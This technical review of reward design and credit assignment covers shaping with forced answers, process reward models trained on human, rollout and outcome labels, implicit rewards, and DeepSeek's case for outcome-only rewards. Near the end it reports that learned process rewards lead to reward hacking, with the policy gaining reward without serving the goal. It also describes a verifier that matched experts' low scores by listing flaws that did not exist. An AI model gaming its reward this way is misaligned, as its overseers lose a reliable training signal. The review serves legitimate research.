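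When solutions were limited to about 2,000 tokens, the tree version raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while GRPO reached 62.0%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so the model had mainly learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

### Rollouts that answer at once

Sampling is also cheaper if each rollout is short. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, cut the reasoning into *episodes*, which are stretches of thought separated by phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After an episode, a prompt tells the model that its time is up and that it must give its best answer. Their method, MRT, treats the model under this prompt as a separate policy, μ, and defines the progress made by an episode z after the text c as

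r(z; c) = J(μ | c, z) − J(μ | c)

where J is the success rate of μ. Training adds this bonus, multiplied by a constant α, to the outcome reward.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model stops after a random number of episodes, then generates one set of rollouts that continue the reasoning and another set that answer immediately. The bonus applies to everything after the stopping point as a single block, which may be why a later paper expresses MRT's bonus as the final outcome minus the potential at that point.

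MRT's gains in accuracy were small. Qu and colleagues report that, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, one model's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.0% with GRPO and to 55.9% with MRT. Another model's rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with GRPO and to 47.1% with MRT. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain two to three times that of GRPO, is the ratio of these small improvements. GRPO also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy.

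Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, combine forced answers with cuts at uncertain points. SHAPE looks for tokens with high *entropy*, where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It divides each solution into 8 segments for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 16 for a model with 4 billion. At each boundary it samples eight forced answers of at most 16 tokens. The advantage of segment k is

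Aₖ = R + α [ γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ) ]

Here R is the outcome reward, Φ is the success rate of the forced answers, and α is 0.3. The discount γₖ lies between 0.9 and 1 and is lower for longer segments. Within a segment, tokens with above-average entropy receive a larger share of the advantage.

Ai and colleagues tested SHAPE on three base models, again with five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy and average solution length.

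| Base model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE is about 3 points more accurate than GRPO and uses nearly 30% fewer tokens. MRT achieves most of this reduction in tokens but improves accuracy for only one of the three models. SHAPE differs from MRT in its cuts, its formula and its treatment of tokens, so it is unclear from the table which change raised accuracy. The placement of the cuts seems to matter least, since the smallest model lost only 0.3 points on AIME 2024 without the entropy-based cuts. The number of cuts matters more, as accuracy rose clearly between one segment and eight and then levelled off.

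### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer gives the success rate of a policy that answers at once, which is not the value of the policy in training. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, show the difference by splitting the value in two. At any prefix, the model either begins its answer or goes on reasoning. In words,

V(s) = P(answer now) × success rate of an immediate answer + P(go on) × expected value after the next segment

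Early in a solution, the model almost always continues, so the second term contributes nearly all of the value. Forcing an answer measures only the success rate in the first term.

In the counting problem, suppose that the model could guess the answer from the bare question one time in ten. With invented forced-answer rates, the two potentials reward different steps:

| Step | Policy's own success rate after the step | Change | Forced-answer success rate after the step | Change |
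|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Plan | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 Restatement | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 Miscount | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 Correction | 0.75 | +0.625 | 0.70 | +0.60 + 0.10 = +0.70 |
| 5 Correct answer | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.30 |

The plan doubles the policy's chance of success but earns no reward when success is measured with forced answers, because the model still can't do the counting without writing it out. The miscount loses only 0.10, because an immediate answer was unlikely to be right anyway. Most of the reward goes to the step that lets the model answer correctly right away.

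Forced answers can also overstate a prefix's value. Qu and colleagues interrupted a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at different points in its solutions. In solutions with more than 40 episodes, the accuracy of its immediate answers often did not improve with further reasoning and sometimes fell. A model that has found the correct answer but tends to abandon it will do better if it has to answer immediately than if it continues reasoning.

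SHAPE credits each segment with its own change in potential, so this potential affects the average update, whereas a baseline would not. The potential favours segments that make an answer available soon, which is useful if short solutions are a goal but undervalues preparation. Interrupting the model may also partly explain why MRT shortens solutions even though its formula has no length penalty. Qu and colleagues leave open which policy μ would be best.

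### One late cut

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad et al., 2026) limits computation while letting the policy finish in its own way. It cuts each solution once, after 90% of the reasoning, and samples eight continuations. Their average success replaces the original outcome reward for the whole solution. Because this reward measures success at one prefix rather than the change between two, it doesn't distinguish between steps, but it does help separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. When a model had solved a hard problem with a short solution, its continuations succeeded only 74% of the time on average.

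With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% for GRPO. The second round of sampling roughly doubled the computation for rollouts. GRPO reached only 91.9% even with eight times as many solutions per problem. Even two continuations gave 94.6%, and sixteen were no better than eight.

The position of the cut matters more. Cutting the reasoning in its first quarter left the model worse than before training, because continuations from there mostly measure how hard the problem is. With the cut at 99%, the text often already contains the answer, and the score fell to 90.6%.

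Other gains were smaller. A Qwen model gained one point over GRPO on AIME 2026, and the Nemotron model gained nothing on one of two coding benchmarks. Qian and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

### Potentials that need no rollouts

A researcher can also compute the success rate of a forced answer without sampling, by appending the reference answer to the prefix and taking the probability the model gives it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that this probability equals the expected success rate of a sampled answer if only an exact match counts. Computing it takes one pass through the model and involves no sampling error. SHAPE's eight rollouts estimate the same quantity, apart from differences in wording,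 which can matter because a model that would write "forty-seven" gives a low probability to "47".

When success is rare, the logarithm of the answer's probability can change substantially even if the probability itself barely changes. If a segment raises the probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the increase is only about 0.0001, but the natural logarithm rises by 4.6. The logarithm can therefore provide a signal even when no rollout succeeds, as in GRPO groups with no correct solution.

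Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two mathematics datasets with checkable answers and two datasets with long, free-form answers. Only the log-probability worked well on all four. The plain probability failed on long answers because the chance of reproducing a long answer word for word is close to zero. Rewarding the log-probability had the side effect of shortening the model's reasoning at first, and on the long-answer datasets the reasoning stayed very short. Training on those datasets did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

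In these experiments, each finished chain of reasoning receives a single score. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also gives one score per chain. It replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and uses the reference answer's log-likelihood as the reward. The paper calls this reward dense because it is graded instead of being 1 or 0, but the reward doesn't show which step helped. Finding that out requires computing the likelihood at every cut in the chain and taking the differences between consecutive cuts.

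RREDCoT does this and also tries to restore the missing part of the value. It uses a reference solution as well as a reference answer, and scores a segment by

[P(answer | s′) − P(answer | s)] + [P(solution | s′) − P(solution | s)]

The second bracket estimates the value of further reasoning, and neither bracket requires the model to generate anything. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that this estimate is biased downwards because it ignores every successful path except the reference solution. They expect the bias to be small in mathematics but warn that the differences could become meaningless if a problem has several dissimilar solutions. In the counting problem, for example, a model could plan to list all the numbers divisible by 3 or 5. That plan is sound, but it could earn a negative reward because it makes a reference solution based on subtracting overlaps less likely.

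Other methods call the reward for a single step *information gain*. *IG-Search* (2026) trains models that look up documents while they reason. The reward for a search is the log-probability of the correct answer given the retrieved documents, minus the average log-probability given random documents. This compares the search with alternatives, not with the prefix before it. The method needs an extra pass for each set of random documents but no sampled answers.

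*Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures each step's gain against a "monotonic historical watermark", which appears to be the highest level reached so far. If only gains above that level count, the correction in the counting problem earns 0.25 instead of 0.625, because the earlier peak was 0.50 and the correction reaches 0.75. The model then can't earn a reward merely by repairing its own mistake.

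*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) redistributes GRPO's score among tokens according to each token's influence on the final answer, without using a potential. One version measures this influence by altering tokens. Another estimates it with a single backward pass, which takes less compute and achieves comparable gains. However, an influential token isn't necessarily a helpful one, since a miscount can also strongly affect the answer.

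In programming, tests can provide partial credit. If a draft passes six of ten tests, 0.6 can serve as its potential. In a proof, the share of subgoals that a checker has verified can also serve as a potential, much like the number of flags collected in the early grid experiments. Computing these potentials requires checking time but no sampled tokens. But they don't cover the reasoning before the first draft, and the share of tests passed is not a success rate, because a program that passes nine of ten tests may use an approach that can never pass the last one.

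### The cost of measuring

The table compares how many tokens each method samples for an 8,000-token solution, assuming eight equal segments and eight samples per cut where a method uses them. The token counts are calculated from each method's design, and the last column gives the resources that the papers report using.

| Source of the potential | Extra sampled tokens | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
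| Full rollouts at seven cuts | 224,000 | VinePPO: iterations up to 2 to 5 times as long as PPO's, on shorter solutions |
| Full rollouts from one cut at 90% | 6,400 | Double-rollout: about twice GRPO's computation for rollouts |
| Forced answers of up to 16 tokens at seven cuts | up to 896 | SHAPE: 1.17 times the training cost with one segment |
| Probability of the reference answer at seven cuts | 0 | One pass over the answer per cut |

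Measuring information gain can take a lot of computation. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) samples 12 answers to measure how much they differ in meaning, which made training 1.9 times slower and added about 150 GPU-hours over 300 steps. Ai and colleagues weigh SHAPE's extra training computation against the computation its shorter solutions save each time someone uses the model.

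## The case for learned reward models

All the potentials in the last section depend on an answer key. A learned reward model needs labels during training, but afterwards it scores a solution from the text alone. It can therefore also score solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows.

Scoring steps with a learned reward model takes little computation. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) obtains the scores of all the steps from a single pass of the reward model over the solution, without sampling the tokens that rollouts need to measure success rates.

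A PRM can also detect an error at the step where it occurs. *Math-Shepherd* gives an example from a Hungarian national exam problem about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. One solution added six 18s in its second step and got 90 instead of 108. The PRM scored that step at 0.53 and later steps at 0.38, while it scored the steps of a correct solution between 0.85 and 0.99. An ORM scored the wrong solution higher than the correct one, 0.84 to 0.73. With the PRM's scores, a search could have dropped the wrong solution after two steps.

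Lightman and colleagues argue that process reward models (PRMs) work well because they make credit assignment easier. Most sampled solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" adds little information. Step labels show where the first mistake is and that the steps before it were sound. Lightman and colleagues also value step scores because people can inspect them and because the scores reward reasoning that people endorse.

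The case for learned reward models depends on their ability to score unfamiliar text accurately. The number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length, as Pan and colleagues point out, so a model trained on a finite dataset has to score prefixes it has never seen. It can do so accurately only if mistakes in new solutions resemble those in its training data.

### How an ORM and a PRM learn

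An ORM reads a problem and a solution and outputs a score r between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L_ORM = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

A correct solution with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. If the model gives a group of solutions the same score, the loss is lowest when that score equals the fraction of the group that is correct, so the score is an estimate of the probability that a solution is correct.

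A PRM outputs a score rᵢ after each of the K steps and has a label yᵢ for each:

L_PRM = −Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

In practice, developers build a learned reward model from a language model. They either train it to write a label after each step or replace its output layer with a small network that produces a number.

The training labels, not the loss, determine what a PRM's score for a step means. If the labels record whether each step is correct, the PRM learns to estimate the probability that the step is correct. If they record how often rollouts from the step succeed, it learns to estimate that success rate.

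Even an outcome reward model (ORM) can learn something about steps. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict at every token whether the solution would be correct, although they used only the last prediction. At an earlier token, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the share of solutions with that prefix that turn out correct. This share is the value of the prefix under the policy that generated the solutions. Those values are hard to learn from one label per solution.

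### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels from people. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. They marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

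The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Obvious mistakes would have taught the PRM little, so the team mostly gave labellers solutions with wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM, which meant that the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each. Labelling took place in ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

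The test was best-of-N on 500 held-out problems, now known as MATH500. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step scores, an estimate of the probability that every step is correct. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. The PRM beat both at every N, and its margin grew with N.

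The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, which were too new to be in the pretraining data. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

However, the ORM was trained on ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and its solutions were chosen at random while the PRM's were selected. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical solutions, labelled by the large PRM instead of by people. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large PRM worked better than those from the answer key, because the PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps.

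In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found little difference between process and outcome supervision on school-level math problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the study having fewer step labels than their own.

Guo and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model has since surpassed the 78.2%, scoring 84.0% on MATH500 after GRPO training, without a reward model to choose among solutions. The experiments that produced the 78.2% didn't train the generator with the PRM's scores, so they support using step labels to build a selector but don't test how well the PRM would work as a training reward.

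### Labels from rollouts

Human labelling is slow, and difficult mathematics requires skilled labellers. *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with rollouts from a model called the *completer*. It gave each step a *hard* label, which is 1 if any rollout from that step succeeds and 0 otherwise. A *soft* label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The table shows both kinds of label for the counting problem, assuming that the eight rollouts from each step succeed at exactly the true rate.

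| Step | Label from a person | Successes in eight rollouts | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Plan | positive | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 Restatement | neutral | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 Miscount | negative | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 Correction | none, since labelling stops at step 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 Correct answer | none | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A person marks the miscount as wrong, but it gets a hard label of 1 because one rollout recovered. If the completer's success rate after an error is one in eight, at least one of eight rollouts recovers 66% of the time, and at least one of four recovers 41% of the time. Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the completer succeeds only one time in twenty after a correct step, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of 0.

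Wang and colleagues checked their hard labels against 160 steps they labelled by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the labels were right. More rollouts produced more false positives and so made the labels less accurate, as the calculation above would suggest. The steps came from school-level problems, on which false negatives should be relatively rare.

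Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, majority voting and an outcome reward model (ORM) each reached about 45% accuracy, and the process reward model (PRM) reached 47.0%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores gave 48.1%. When the PRM provided step rewards for PPO, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM provided the reward.

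A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels was better at selecting among Llama models' solutions than one trained on PRM800K. Math-Shepherd had four times as much data, and PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4, which writes different solutions from Llama models. Automatic labels have a practical advantage here because developers can generate them for solutions from whichever model they want to score.

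Labelling by rollouts moves the sampling computation from when the reward model is used to when it is built. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, calculated that building a process reward model (PRM) with rollout labels took 38.8 times as much computation as their own method, which trains only on outcome labels.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of rollouts needed with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the first error by binary search. It samples eight rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first half. Finding the error in a solution of 16 pieces takes four rounds of rollouts, compared with 16 if every piece is checked.

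OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favours rollouts that failed even though most others from the same prefix succeeded, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as checking every step. Luo and colleagues trained their PRM on 1.5 million of these labels.

The OmegaPRM paper reports that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a majority vote. Majority voting alone reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data added none. For Gemma 2 27B, majority voting alone reached 54.7%, and weighting the votes with OmegaPRM raised this to 58.2%.

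### What rollout labels get wrong

Alibaba's Qwen team built a PRM using the *Math-Shepherd* recipe and was disappointed with it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), the team attributes the problem to both the labels and the usual way of testing PRMs.

Best-of-N tests a PRM only by the final answers it selects. ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests its judgment of steps. The PRM has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Let a be its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one. The benchmark's score is

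F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that approves everything has a = 0 and scores zero. The four problem sets range from school-level word problems to olympiad problems.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on four datasets. Two had rollout labels, one had labels from a large language model prompted to judge each step, and one was PRM800K.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
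|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the four process reward models (PRMs), the one trained on human labels was by far the best at judging steps, though it used the least data. The one trained on Qwen's rollout labels was the best at selecting answers, but all four were worse at this than majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

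Rollout labels worked worst on hard problems. On olympiad problems from one of the four sets, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts found the first error in 13% of the faulty solutions and accepted only 41% of the sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first error in 36% and accepted 87%, although its labels covered only the easier MATH problems.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing whether a step is correct from its success rate, which depends on what the completer can do next. A PRM trained on rollouts is therefore partly a value model, which lowers its score on ProcessBench. Success rates can still be useful as rewards. Process advantage verifiers, for example, are learned models designed to predict the change in a success rate.

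The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. With labels for correctness, it makes sense to use the product or the lowest score. With success rates, the last score already reflects the whole solution. In the counting problem, the product of the five success rates is 0.02 and the lowest is 0.125, but the last is 1, and the solution is correct. In the Qwen team's tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the lowest score worked best for the others.

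A PRM may lose points in best-of-N for rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through wrong steps. The team manually checked solutions with correct answers and found that many had wrong steps, more often on harder problems. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, every other open PRM they tested found the error less than half the time. Several gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests they were mainly judging the answer, as an ORM does.

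To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite with their own rollouts, as their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. The better format may therefore depend on how developers filter the labels and on how the test defines correctness.

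The final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion version scored 78.3. In best-of-8, the larger PRM reached 69.3% and Qwen's ORM of the same size reached 68.9%, so being much better at judging steps gave the PRM almost no advantage in selecting finished solutions.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels altogether. They write the ORM's score as a comparison between two language models, one in training (π_φ) and a fixed reference model (π_ref):

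r(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here y is a complete solution and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in the paper. A sigmoid converts r(y) into a number between 0 and 1, and training uses an ordinary outcome loss, such as the ORM loss above. This makes correct solutions more probable under π_φ than under the reference model, and wrong ones less probable.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so r(y) splits into one reward per token:

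rₜ = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | y_<t) / π_ref(yₜ | y_<t) ]

where y_<t is the prefix before token t. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. These are *implicit* rewards, since the model learns them without a label for any token or step.

Let qₜ be the sum of the rewards up to token t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

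qₜ = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

where the average is over the completions that the reference model would write from the prefix. To see why, note that exp(r(y)/β) is simply π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), and split each probability into one for the prefix and one for the rest. Averaging over the reference model's completions multiplies each term by π_ref(rest | prefix), which cancels the same factor in the denominator. This leaves π_φ(prefix)/π_ref(prefix) times the sum of π_φ(rest | prefix) over all possible completions. That sum is 1, and β times the logarithm of the remaining ratio is qₜ.

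The quantity qₜ therefore behaves like a value. It lies between the average and highest scores of the completions, approaching the average for large β and the highest for small β. Soft labels correspond to the average and hard labels to the highest score, so Yuan and colleagues hope qₜ will avoid the worst errors of both.

The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so it holds for any two language models, even two that can't do mathematics. It shows that the token rewards agree with the model's score for whole solutions, but that score may be wrong.

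In best-of-N tests with three generators, the version trained with the ORM loss averaged 48.4% and one trained on pairs of correct and wrong solutions averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a PRM that Yuan and colleagues trained on rollout labels. Adding rollout labels to their own method did not improve it further.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these rewards to train a policy. Their method, PRIME, repeats a short cycle:

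1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks them as right or wrong.
2. The implicit PRM assigns a reward to every token.
3. The checker's marks serve as labels for updating the PRM.
4. The policy learns from the token rewards and the outcome rewards together.

The process reward model starts as a copy of the initial policy, which is also the reference model, so all its rewards are zero at first. It needs no separate training beforehand. Updating it on fresh solutions keeps it accurate as the policy changes. Doing this with human or rollout labels would require far more labelling.

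Cui and colleagues tested PRIME using a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, the average score had risen from 28.8% to 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and to 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps required with outcome rewards alone, although each step also involves running and updating the PRM. Gains from PRIME with other algorithms ranged from under 2 points for GRPO to almost 4 for PPO.

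A further experiment indicates where the gain comes from. Since rₜ is the change in q, the token rewards are differences in a potential, but the potential of a finished solution is r(y), not zero. They therefore don't meet the condition for leaving the best policy unchanged. Write R for the checker's reward and q for the sum up to the current prefix. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of weighting a token:

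- implicit values as a baseline: R − q
- implicit rewards added to the outcome reward: R + r(y) − q

The second weight did much better, while the first did not improve on using R alone. The two differ only by r(y), the PRM's score for the whole solution, so in this comparison the benefit seems to come from adding a second, graded score for the finished solution, with q acting only as a baseline. Although the rewards are dense in form, the experiment gives little evidence that judging individual tokens helped.

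*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, which act over many turns. It trains the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and computes a reward for each action. Training on pairs avoids PRIME's reliance on outcomes that are simply right or wrong.

### Verifiers that write out a check

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes implicit, discriminative and generative PRMs. A discriminative PRM outputs scores directly, while a generative one writes an analysis of the solution before giving its verdict. In the counting problem, a generative PRM could list the multiples of 15 and find six of them before judging step 3. A discriminative PRM has to recognize the miscount in a single pass.

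Earlier generative PRMs learned from step labels, which came from humans for ThinkPRM and from rollouts for GenPRM. Both also learned from checks written by larger models. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that step labels are unnecessary. In its method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the step marks, even though the reward doesn't directly measure their accuracy.

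The method relies on the fact that checking the steps is a good way to predict the result. Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written analysis Z adds about the true step labels Y, beyond the model's initial reading R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading. The second term depends on the prediction error rate Pₑ, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the step labels were known. If two outcomes are equally likely after the first reading, the step labels fully determine the outcome, and the model errs 10% of the time, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

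This guarantee is weak. The bound can never exceed one bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong, while locating the first error in a seven-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take three bits. The bound also applies only to the analysis, not to the step marks that follow it. The main evidence for TIPS is experimental.

Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. The instruction-tuned version of the model improved from 63.8 to 77.7. An implicit PRM built on that version reached only 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions. The advantage seems to come from having the model write out its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the instruction-tuned model output labels without reasoning, training improved its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

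A model that gets better at predicting outcomes doesn't always get better at judging steps. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept improving at predicting outcomes, but its judgment of steps peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently learned to recognize wrong solutions without locating their errors. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not have this problem.

Learned scorers also save less compute when they write out their checks. The instruction-tuned TIPS model writes about 1,800 tokens per solution, which is far less than full rollouts require for a long solution but more than a single pass.

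Proofs often have no answer key to check against, but a learned verifier can grade them. DeepSeekMath-V2, released by DeepSeek in November 2025, includes a generative verifier that lists the flaws in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier was first trained to match experts' scores. Because it could match a low score while listing flaws that didn't exist, DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs, which also earned reward for assessing its own proofs accurately. The proof-writing model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and, with a large amount of computation per problem, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier judges individual steps in its analysis, but the reward is for the proof as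 a whole.

### Scores on step-error benchmarks

The table shows ProcessBench scores from Fan and colleagues' comparison. A prompted judge is a general language model with no special training for the task.

| Model | Type | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *Math-Shepherd* data | Discriminative | Rollouts | 28.9 |
| Implicit PRM, 4B, 197,000 solutions | Implicit | Outcomes | 41.5 |
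| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Discriminative | People | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | Generative | People and a stronger model | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Generative | Rollouts and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Discriminative | Rollouts and a judge | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted judge | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted judge | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B thinking model | Generative | Outcomes | 85.2 |
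| o1-mini | Prompted judge | None | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, has the highest score even though it was not trained as a process reward model (PRM). It had also scored highest in Zhang and colleagues' comparison in January 2025. A general model that reasons well can therefore judge steps better than most specialized PRMs, though it uses more computation per solution.

Verifiers that get better at judging steps again improve less at selecting solutions. Fan and colleagues had several verifiers choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Majority voting was right 67.8% of the time, and at least one of the eight solutions was right 78.1% of the time. Training raised the TIPS thinking model's ProcessBench score by 25 points and its best-of-8 accuracy by half a point, from 72.8% to 73.3%.

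Other benchmarks test more than the location of the first error. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, PRMBench also classifies errors under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, and MR-Ben covers medicine, biology, chemistry and programming as well as mathematics.

An agent's work is harder to judge than a mathematical solution. AgentProcessBench measures how often a verifier finds the first faulty action in an agent's work. TIPS raised the thinking model's accuracy on this benchmark from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case there may be no single wrong step to find.

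## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Shaping and learned reward models have to beat training on the outcome reward alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, gives the basic argument for outcome rewards. For many tasks, nobody can easily demonstrate the right steps, but a program can check the result. The model can therefore learn without demonstrations, and because a program assigns the reward, there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

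The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a first version of the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The DeepSeek team trained it with GRPO directly from a base model, with 16 solutions per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and although the reward had no term for checking, the model increasingly went back to check earlier steps, which is how the miscount in the counting problem gets repaired.

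The team started without human-written solutions because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The same concern applies to human step labels, which reflect the labelers' views of what makes a good step.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores and tree search

The team had tried PRMs early on, and it lists three problems with them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
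- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy finds ways to gain reward that don't serve the goal. Retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the pipeline.

The team still considered PRMs good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding search, but in large-scale training it found their advantages limited compared with the extra computation they required.

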